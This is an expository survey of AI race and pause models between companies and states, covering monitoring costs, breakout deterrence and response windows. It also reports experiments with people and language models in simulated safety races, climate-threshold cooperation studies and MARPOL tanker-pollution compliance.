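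The leader could instead keep developing slowly. At full speed it puts half of its computing power into capability research, but about 0.86 per cent would be enough to stay ahead indefinitely. The common rule in Gan's earlier model of competing companies, which cut the risk of catastrophe to 6 per cent, allows only 0.06 per cent. At that pace, a foreign follower would overtake the leader after about 13.6 months. A rule that works well among companies in one country may therefore slow them too much for their government to accept.

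Gan tested two domestic rules that raise the global risk if a foreign follower keeps racing. The first is a ceiling on monthly risk, which slows a company whenever its AI becomes too dangerous. The second requires companies to use older models for their AI research. Without a foreign rival, the ceiling lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and the research rule lowers it to 68 per cent.

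| Leader's policy | Global risk | Caused by leader's AI | Caused by follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Older models for research | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Fixed shares: 5% research, 25% safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |

(Rounding explains why some rows do not add up exactly.)

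The ceiling and the older-models rule slow the leader mainly near the end, when its AI is already very capable and each extra month is dangerous. This gives the follower, which builds up safety knowledge only half as fast, time to build similarly capable AI. The leader's AI becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe, but the follower's becomes much more likely to. Fixed shares do better because they spread the delay over the whole period and put more computing power into safety.

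These figures assume that the danger from both states ends when either one finishes, perhaps because the winner can then defend everyone. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, the risk is 99 per cent in a race, 94 per cent with the leader's pause and 86 per cent with the fixed shares. Gan also assumes that the follower races no matter what the leader does. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of races between states, found that a state well behind might not use a risky technology unless it catches up. With such a follower, it would be safer for the leader to slow down alone than the table suggests.

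### When both states would keep a pause

If both states pause for 12 months, the risk is 27 per cent, hardly lower than when the leader pauses alone. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. The risk falls to 7 per cent with a shared pause of 24 months and to 2.3 per cent with one of 36 months. These reductions assume that the danger ends when the first state finishes. If it doesn't, a 24-month shared pause leaves a risk of 79 per cent.

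Each state may still be tempted by a breakout, a secret or sudden advance after it has agreed to hold back. Gan represents the temptation with these payoffs:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

He calculated the payoffs from assumed values. Each state values survival at 1 and control of the technology at 4. If both pause or both advance, each expects half of that control, an expected value of 2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if only one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A shared pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each state.

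This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both states advance. With monitoring, inspectors may discover a breakout while the other state still has time to respond. If they do, the other state will restart its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6, and the state that broke out will get 1.0 instead of 3.2.

A state gets 2.5 if it keeps the agreement, 3.2 if it breaks out without being discovered in time, and 1.0 if it is discovered in time. It therefore has no reason to break out if the chance of timely discovery is at least about 32 per cent (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5). This low standard deters a government that calculates as the model assumes, but one that broke out anyway would succeed about two times in three. A state that wanted protection against a reckless rival would need much more monitoring.

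Each state also has to pay for the monitoring. Cooperation raises its payoff from 1.0 to 2.5, so it will pay no more than 1.5. Gan's condition for cooperation is therefore that the monitoring needed to deter a breakout must cost no more than either state gains from cooperating. Meeting this condition makes a shared pause possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual racing is still an equilibrium. Each state also has to expect the other to comply.

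### Why the response window shrinks

A state's response window is the time it has to act after a rival begins a breakout and before the rival's gain is decisive. If the follower breaks out, Gan sets the leader's window equal to the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart. In the main example, the leader can restart at once.

The capability gap does not change during the pause, but both states keep installing chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power. A secret programme that starts one year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. Diffusion does not speed up in the same way, so the catch-up time falls by less than half, from 12 months to 8.61.

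If the window is shorter, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of finding a breakout in time, so monitoring costs more.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 | yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 | yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 | yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 | yes |
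| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 | no |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time drops below the critical window at month 18.9. From then on, neither state would pay for enough monitoring, even though both have kept the agreement and the leader is as far ahead as on the first day.

Changing one assumption at a time moves this date considerably:

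| Change to the example | Last month at which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |

Matched safety research makes a shared pause safer, and therefore worth more to both states, though it does not slow the follower's catch-up. In the simulated 36-month pause, it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk in the payoffs, which raises the gain from cooperating from 1.5 to 1.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. Inspectors would also have to check the safety research, and the longer agreement is lost if this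 raises the unit cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could hold until little more than four months remain. After month 31.8, a breakout could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so the payoffs for a successful breakout no longer apply. If monitoring cost twice as much, enough of it would cost 1.72 on the first day, which is more than either state gains, so they would never sign.

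Plan A's five-year pause would extend past all of these dates. Gan suggests that a long agreement could require faster detection as time passes, or schedule an earlier restart. Plan A's joint control of chip supply might also help, because the window shortens as computing power grows.

The AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade for a breakout and Gan's estimate of 12 months describe different events. The longer estimate is for a state that trains AI on a small hidden stock of chips until it has a decisive advantage. Gan's is for a follower that secretly resumes its normal programme and draws level with a paused leader. He treats drawing level as decisive, which is a strong assumption. If the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the follower would overtake the leader, but the leader would still finish the race first, less than four months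 after restarting. So the shrinking window matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

### Rivals that are closer together

An agreement is harder to sustain when the follower has nearly as much computing power as the leader. A follower with equal computing power that relies only on its own research closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither state would pay for that much at the original price, but at half the price an agreement could at least begin.

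If the states are also equal in capability, one that breaks out of the pause takes the lead immediately, and no amount of monitoring can prevent that. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead is not decisive. The pause can hold until month 12.4 if a state needs a lead of 12 months' progress to gain a decisive advantage, but it cannot hold at all if six months' progress is enough.

How long the agreement can last also depends on how much control each state expects to gain from a race. In the main example, each expects half. If the leader expects 60 per cent, the follower gains less from a shared pause, and the agreement can last only until month 2.9. A wider lead may therefore give the leader more time to respond but make the follower less willing to cooperate. Gan varies the two effects separately and does not estimate which would be stronger.

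*The IAEA Solution* models a different bargain, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, this bargain prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

### How much danger the states expect

The scenario assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, before any foreign rival adds to the risk, as in the model of companies. The payoffs in the agreement game are based on lower risks, which Gan describes as the stakes as governments see them.

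When the game uses the scenario's own risks, the agreement cannot hold at the start. A race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout. The follower would then lose nothing if inspectors found its secret programme, so monitoring could not deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make the leader's threat to respond believable. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive.

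A pause is also hard to sustain when the danger is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the threat to restart is believable from the first day, but the states gain less from pausing. The agreement can hold only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. In Gan's model of states, more danger makes a shared pause more valuable but can also make the threat to restart unbelievable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of companies, by contrast, a high enough hazard makes pacing possible without any threat.

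The only drawback of monitoring in Gan's model is the resources it uses. He leaves out the risk that inspectors will learn something of military value, which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued helps to explain why arms control is rare. He also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Both simplifications make an agreement look easier than it may be. But he doesn't model repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier because each state would have future agreements to lose.

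### What if safety research is slow?

A pause helps only if safety knowledge grows in the meantime, so Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how productive safety research would have to be. He models a single developer whose regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below about 1 per cent and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The 12-month deadline represents the lead over a foreign rival, which the model does not otherwise include.

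Without any safety research, the final AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. This would take about 17 months if the developer put all its computing power into safety and research were as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the permitted delay extends this to 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, the developer cannot keep both promises. In practice, the research would have to be more productive than that, because the developer also needs computing power to build the AI.

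A developer can come close to this limit by first putting all its computing power into safety, then following the full-speed path later than it otherwise would. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a developer that starts a year late can keep the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Even if research is only just productive enough for this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

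Growing computing power makes it easier for a developer to catch up after a delay, but harder to protect a pause between states. A risk ceiling can protect people from a developer's own AI, but when *Agreements Have a Clock* also includes the danger from a foreign follower, the ceiling it tests makes the world less safe. In both models, an early delay gives better results than a late one.

### What each state knows about the other

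Declarations and chip counts expose cheating, but they also reveal each state's strength to its rival. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied how such knowledge affects a race without an agreement. They added luck to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the team with the highest capability minus safety always won. They call a race decisive if a small advantage greatly improves the chance of winning.

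More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting safety. When public information shows states that they are far apart in capability, they compete less, but when it shows that they are close, they cut safety sharply. The calming effect is stronger when luck plays a large part, and public information is then safer than private information. Public information is more dangerous when the race is highly decisive and the states are bitter rivals. In one example, it becomes more dangerous than private information once a lead of 0.1, on a capability scale from 0 to 1.44, gives about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

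The earlier finding that openness can make a race more dangerous therefore holds mainly for decisive races. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states are more likely to see a race as decisive when they expect rapid progress. Two states that expected rapid progress and declared nearly equal AI programmes might race harder if their agreement later failed. The model includes no agreement or inspectors, so it can't be used to weigh this risk against the deterrence that Gan describes.

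Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race becomes more dangerous when the losing state's work can cause a disaster too. Each state then has less control over the total risk, so it gives up more safety for a better chance of winning. Gan's simulations omit this response because the follower never adjusts its safety effort.

Cases from the Cold War, chosen to explain the model rather than to test it, illustrate the effects of information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States responded by rapidly building more of its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information could also speed up a race. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 showed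 American leaders how far the Soviet space programme had come. They made their own delayed programme a priority again and had the first American satellite in orbit four months later.

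## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

Formal models assume that companies and states work out which choice serves them best. Experimenters can test part of this assumption by paying people to take part in a simplified race and recording their choices.

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran a simulated race online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They paired strangers, who each acted for a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which added 1.0 to their progress, and an unsafe move, which added 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 0.2 probability of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. Players could see both companies' previous moves and progress before choosing again.

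Players earned points worth 2p each. If both moved safely, each earned 1 point, and if both moved unsafely, each earned 2. If their moves differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The player with more progress at the end won another 100 points (£2), and tied players split this prize.

Unsafe moves also raised a player's risk of a setback. The risk was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a player who moved unsafely in three rounds out of nine had a 20 per cent risk. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, but those who had a setback lost everything they had earned in the race, including the prize.

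The table gives the expected points of a player who makes the same move in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

With a maximum risk of 10 per cent, an unsafe player does better whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. With a maximum of 60 or 90 per cent, the payoffs in the table form an assurance game, in which a player does best by matching the rival's choice.

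But players could change their moves from round to round, so a player who was always safe was easy to exploit. A rival could make one unsafe move, gain a lead of half a step and win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that move carries a risk of less than 7 per cent.

### What people chose

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on the results. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe move 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%.

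Before collecting any data, Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. They added the 10 per cent group later. Players in that group were significantly less careful, but the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans, for example, made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. Domingos and Han also measured people's general appetite for risk beforehand by asking them to choose among six gambles, but it did not predict how they played.

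After these predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest pattern was that players tended to follow their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe. For a player who would otherwise be unsafe half the time, this would raise the share of unsafe moves to about 70 per cent. The effect was weaker, and just short of statistical significance, in an analysis that accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

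The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. When both players had just moved safely, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when Domingos and Han left each player's opening move out of the analysis. For players who had just moved unsafely against a safe rival, the estimates suggested that being ahead slightly increased the odds of another unsafe move.

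Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to a fear of falling behind. A simpler explanation is also possible. Under the rules, a player with little hope of winning has almost no reason to fear a setback and earns more in each round by being unsafe, and some of the players who were behind may have noticed this.

### Four strategies

Domingos and Han then asked whether a few simple strategies could reproduce these choices. They used four:

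- Always Safe makes only safe moves.
- Always Unsafe makes only unsafe moves.
- Conditionally Safe starts with a safe move and then copies the rival's previous move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with an unsafe move and then copies the rival's previous move.

In a simulated population of 100, players tend to adopt strategies that earn more, but sometimes switch strategy at random. When earnings strongly influence which strategies players adopt, the most common strategy is Always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60 per cent and Conditionally Safe at 90 per cent.

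Conditionally Safe does well at 90 per cent because losing is safer than winning. Against an unsafe rival, it falls half a step behind in the first round and then keeps pace. It collects the higher payments for unsafe moves but always finishes second, so it never faces a setback.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, simulated players under strong selection for earnings are unsafe 99.2, 98.0 and 1.9 per cent of the time when the risk is 10, 60 and 90 per cent. People's behaviour changed less sharply with risk. To approximate it, Domingos and Han had to make earnings almost irrelevant to which strategies spread. Their model then reproduces the higher share of unsafe moves at 10 per cent and the small difference between 60 and 90 per cent. With so much randomness, however, even unprofitable strategies remain common, so the fit is only weak evidence that people used the model's four strategies.

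### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player race. Each model played against copies of itself, producing 60 records of play per model. Pham and colleagues compared these with the records of 340 people.

They also sorted people's play into four styles, such as starting cautiously or starting aggressively and then copying the rival. The last column of the table shows how much of each model's play fell into its most common style.

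| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Play in the most common style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% |
| People | 56% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 83% |

Most of the models were more uniform than people. This is partly expected, because 60 games by one model are more like 60 games by one person than games by 60 different people. Each model also played against copies of itself, so it faced a narrow range of opponents.

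The models also responded to different things. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every level of risk. Claude Opus 5 almost always made unsafe moves when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, which roughly fits the payoffs for two players who behave alike. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, but it did little to predict GPT-5-nano's next move. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but its choices followed no pattern as clear as these.

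A model can play plausibly without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested for this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22.2 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7 per cent. Larger models may do much better, but Pham and colleagues did not give the seven this test.

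Wording had a large effect too. When Pham and colleagues presented the same game to Qwen through eight different stories, its share of unsafe moves ranged from zero to about a third. Other models' shares of unsafe moves rose by 51 to 98 percentage points when the description of the company's executive changed from very cautious to very fond of risk.

These differences would matter if a company or government asked a language model how to respond to a rival. If models advise the way they play, GPT-5-nano would usually recommend care and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would usually recommend speed in the same situation. A passing remark about the client's boldness might change the recommendation more than any fact about the rival. Two rivals that consulted the same model might receive the same advice, which could keep both careful or lead both to race. Pham and colleagues tested only how the models play,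 not whether they give advice in the same way.

### Races with more companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, but only with the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16.2 per cent of the time with three companies, 26.8 per cent with four and 21.9 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano made them between 83 and 87 per cent of the time. In Gan's model of competing companies, adding companies usually increases the total danger. These experiments are a poor test of that prediction, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

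In these larger races, falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the models made unsafe moves. When the instructions did not describe the executive, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 33.1 per cent of the time in last place and 19.7 per cent in the lead. When they described a risk-loving executive, it made them 50.2 per cent of the time in last place and 63.2 per cent in the lead. The reversal may have occurred only because unsafe moves had put those companies in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same in every position.

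### Who suffers the disaster

In both race experiments, a setback affects only the player who took the risk, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a disaster ruins both companies. A careful player in the experiments can lose the prize to a reckless rival but can't suffer a setback from the rival's risks, so the experiments leave out one reason to want an agreement.

The difference also affects retaliation, because a player in the race experiments who answers an unsafe move with another takes on only a private risk. If the disaster were shared, the same response would increase the danger for both players. People might then hesitate to retaliate, which would make it safer to break an agreement, or they might be more reluctant to break one. The race experiments cannot show which effect is stronger. The similar behaviour at 60 and 90 per cent also does not refute the theoretical claim that a large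 enough shared danger encourages restraint.

### When everyone shares the loss

Experiments on climate negotiation model a shared disaster more closely. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each to a common fund. Every chip in the fund paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips to reach a threshold, every member lost €15. The instructions did not mention the climate.

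Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but nobody had to keep their pledge. Groups that knew the threshold was 150 chips bought 150.9 on average, and eight out of ten avoided the loss. In both groups that failed, one member had bought far fewer chips than promised. Other groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200. They proposed higher targets but bought only 77.2 chips on average, and all ten suffered the loss.

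Simple arithmetic shows why. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine students buy 15 chips each, the tenth can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays each student, so an expensive chip costs five times what it returns to its buyer. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten students together. Each student therefore wants the others to buy expensive chips but does better by not buying them, which turns the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

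Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have the same harmful effect. When groups knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, they bought 155.5 chips on average and all ten groups avoided disaster.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then tested how precisely a group needs to know the threshold to cooperate. With these payoffs, theory predicts that cooperation can hold only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than about 15.8 chips. They ran three more versions of the experiment with 300 more students and compared the results with the earlier ones.

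| Possible thresholds | Average chips bought | Students who kept their pledges | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | 55% | none |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | 46% | none |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 18% | none |

Cooperation broke down close to where the theory predicted. In the 145-to-155 version, the other six groups still had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. In the 140-to-160 version, no group bought even 140 chips.

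Each group played for money only once, so nobody could respond to a broken pledge. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people in groups of six contributed over ten rounds. Groups that began with a very uncertain threshold again cooperated poorly if the uncertainty remained. Halfway through, some groups learned that the threshold lay within 10 per cent of a given value. This increased cooperation and made disaster less likely, though not reliably. Narrowing the range to within 30 per cent did not have the same effect.

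These results are discouraging for AI developers. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies know which level of capability is safe, but real companies have no agreed estimate of the level at which they would lose control of an AI system. Convincing rivals that a disaster would be severe may not be enough if each can still hope that one more advance is harmless. Better measurement of dangerous abilities could help, but perhaps only if it greatly narrows the range in which the threshold could lie. The alternative is to add a penalty that does not depend on knowing the threshold, such as the trade restrictions that Barrett and Dannenberg suggest for countries that stay outside a treaty.

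### Small stakes and anonymous players

A student in these experiments risks €15, while a company could lose billions and a government may fear for its security. People have less reason to be careful when the stakes are small, so the experiments may exaggerate how often they would gamble. The experiments also leave out investors, military rivals and other pressures that make real competitors hurry, which could lead them to understate it. Nobody can say in advance which effect is larger, so the 56 per cent of unsafe moves in the online race should not be read as an estimate of how often a company would cut safety.

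Comparisons between groups in the same experiment are more informative. Barrett and Dannenberg randomly assigned students to versions of the experiment, so the uncertain threshold probably caused the collapse in contributions. The collapse shows that sincere-sounding pledges can fail even among people who would all gain by keeping them. Companies and states might respond less sharply, but they would face the same incentive to leave the last, most expensive precautions to others.

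Anonymity probably makes cooperation harder. Players in the online race could not talk to each other, and neither they nor the students had a public reputation to protect. AI companies know their rivals by name and deal with them for years, and their customers and employees may object if they break a promise. But companies and states can hide what they are doing, whereas the experimenters showed every player the rival's true moves.

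An organisation also decides differently from a person with two minutes to choose. Its lawyers, engineers and managers can check one another's reasoning, but they can disagree about what the organisation wants.

None of these experiments let players pay for inspections or impose an agreed penalty on anyone who cheated. Domingos and Han propose adding monitoring, binding commitments, liability and a coordinated slowdown to later versions of the race. Until someone tests such measures in a simulated race, evidence on whether they work has to come from real agreements.

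## Oil tankers and ozone: when a costlier rule worked because it could be checked

Many real agreements depend on inspections and penalties. A company that cares only about profit will follow a rule when complying costs less than the penalty it can expect for a violation:

*c* < *p* × *F*

Here *c* is the cost of complying, *p* is the chance that somebody catches and punishes a violation, and *F* is the penalty.

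Suppose governments can prevent the same harm with either of two rules, and the penalty for breaking each is 50. The first rule, a limit on pollution, costs a company only 1 to obey, but inspectors catch just 1 per cent of violations, so the expected penalty is 0.5 and the company ignores the limit. The second rule requires equipment that costs 3, but inspectors notice missing equipment 90 per cent of the time, so the expected penalty is 45 and the company installs it. The limit would work only if inspectors caught more than 2 per cent of violations or the penalty rose above 100, while the equipment rule would still work if inspectors caught only one violator in fifteen.

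If every company complied and each prevented damage worth 10, the limit would yield a net gain of 9 per company and the equipment rule 7. But companies that care only about profit would not obey the limit, so it would gain nothing. If some companies obey out of conscience or habit, the limit is the better rule only when more than about 78 per cent of companies obey it (0.78 × 9 is about 7). Whether the costlier rule is better therefore depends on how many companies would break the cheaper one. These numbers are invented, but governments have tried both kinds of rule on oil tankers.

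### Two rules for the same oil

Until the 1950s, a tanker that had delivered its cargo would fill some of its empty tanks with seawater, as ballast, and wash out others. The water mixed with oil left on the tank walls, and captains emptied the mixture into the sea before reaching port because that was the cheapest way to get rid of the oil. Ronald Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the oil left behind at about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons for an average tanker. Tankers discharged a million tons or more a year this way, about twice as much as accidents released.

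The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, known as MARPOL, dates from 1973. Governments revised it in 1978, and it took effect in October 1983. It contains three limits on what a tanker may discharge:

- Within 50 miles of a coast, and in specially protected areas, ballast water must leave no visible trace of oil.
- Elsewhere, a tanker may discharge no more than 60 litres of oil per mile.
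- Over a whole voyage in ballast, it may discharge no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity.

The last limit allows only about one-sixtieth of the oil that an average tanker would otherwise dump. Oil companies supported these limits as the cheapest way to reduce pollution. They already had a method for meeting them, called load on top. The crew pumps the oily water into one tank, waits for the oil to float to the top, drains off the water underneath, and loads the next cargo on top of the remaining oil. Szepes's *MARPOL 73/78* traces this method to a group of companies led by Shell.

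MARPOL also requires large tankers to carry equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing uses the cargo itself, instead of seawater, to clean the tanks. What a tanker had to carry depended on when it was built:

| Year of construction | Required equipment |
|---|---|
| Before 1980 | Segregated ballast tanks or crude oil washing |
| 1980 to 1982 | Segregated ballast tanks |
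| After 1982 | Both |

Most shipping states objected that the discharge limits could give the same protection for less money. Segregated tanks added about $5 million to the cost of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage, according to Mitchell. Careful handling of the oil could instead save $17,000 a voyage, because less of it went overboard.

Some economists shared the objection. In *An Economic Analysis of Controls on the Discharge of Oil at Sea*, Heaver and Waters (1974) argued that the right amount of pollution control varies with the route and the volume of trade, and that it may be cheapest to equip only part of the world's fleet. They worried negotiators would favour the most tangible and least controversial measures over the most efficient ones. However, the efficient rule was also hard to agree on. Governments had drafted very similar discharge limits in 1969, but by November 1973 only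 20 of the necessary 32 had signed, partly because some wanted to end discharges completely.

### Which rule shipowners followed

In *Regime design matters* (1994), Mitchell found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment requirement than with the limits on discharges. Both rules covered the same countries over the same period, and both gave shipowners strong financial reasons to cheat, so Mitchell attributed the difference to the design of the rules. The tanker case is unusually informative because most comparisons between treaties also involve different countries, industries and costs.

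One reason he gives is that the equipment rule made violations easier to see. To catch an illegal discharge, a government usually needed an aircraft or a naval vessel in the right place at the right time. But an inspector could check for ballast tanks in any port, or while the ship was still being built.

The whole-voyage limit was an exception, because inspectors could check it at the port where a tanker loaded its next cargo. A tanker that arrived with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped oil on the way. But this left the checking to oil-exporting countries, which had no obvious reason to delay their customers' ships.

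The two rules also differed in who could punish a violation. If a tanker discharged more than 60 litres a mile, only its flag state, the country where it was registered, could prosecute. Szepes notes that flag states had been reluctant to prosecute under the earlier oil treaty of 1954. If a government has a one in ten chance of spotting a discharge, and a court then has a one in ten chance of punishing it, the combined chance is 1 per cent, as in the invented example. But a port state that found equipment missing could detain the ship on its own authority until the ship no longer threatened the sea, and the owner would lose money every day.

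Mitchell adds that the equipment rule cost governments less to enforce, because it built on existing arrangements, and that it prevented violations instead of just deterring them. A captain with segregated tanks has no oily ballast water to dump. The owner decides whether to comply once, when ordering the ship, whereas compliance with a discharge limit depends on what the crew does on every voyage.

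Careful handling saved $17,000 a voyage, but shipowners still needed a rule because the saving did not necessarily go to the people who did the work. Oil companies owned much of the cargo, while many tankers belonged to independent shipping companies. Mitchell reports that the oil companies liked the whole-voyage limit because it forced those independent owners to conserve oil.

### What the equipment did not stop

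A tanker with the required tanks can still pollute, so compliance with the equipment rule is an imperfect measure of how well the rule worked. Szepes cites estimates that the oil released by ships fell from about 2 million tons a year in the late 1980s to 450,000 tons by 2007. He credits MARPOL with the decline, but the totals don't show how much of it came from the equipment, the discharge limits, or changes in the shipping trade.

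Illegal discharges continued. *Marine Pollution* (2000), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's investigative office, counted almost 2,400 confirmed cases of foreign commercial ships dumping oil, garbage or other harmful substances in American coastal waters from 1993 to 1998.

*Cost Savings Stemming from Non-Compliance with International Environmental Regulations* (Crist, 2003), a study for the OECD, reported that nearly half of the ships inspected by port states broke at least one rule on storing or disposing of oil, though many of these violations were minor or unintentional. Crist estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of the world's fleet persistently ignored environmental rules. The largest source of illegally discharged oil was sludge from heavy fuel, which both tankers and other ships produce. Ships carry equipment to treat this waste, but it works only if the owner maintains it and the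 crew uses it.

In Crist's examples, an operator that let its equipment fail and dumped the waste at sea could save between about $50,000 and nearly $400,000 a year. If the chance of punishment is 10 per cent a year, the fine has to exceed ten times the saving, or about $500,000 to $4 million, to deter a purely profit-seeking owner. A fine equal to the saving, which Crist calls the bare minimum, would deter such an owner only if punishment were certain.

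This suggests that equipment requirements work best when the equipment removes the opportunity to cheat, as segregated tanks largely do. Equipment that someone has to run and repair every day leaves much of that opportunity in place.

### Why more states joined

Even a rule that is easy to check does little if shipping countries stay out of the treaty. No court or police force can make them join, and Barrett (2000) points out that a state that joins may still choose not to comply. In *Environment and Statecraft*, Scott Barrett, who also ran the climate experiments with Dannenberg, argues that a treaty has to change states' incentives so that cooperating is in their interest. He thinks most treaties fail to do this. A treaty that does is self-enforcing, because its members gain nothing by leaving or cheating.

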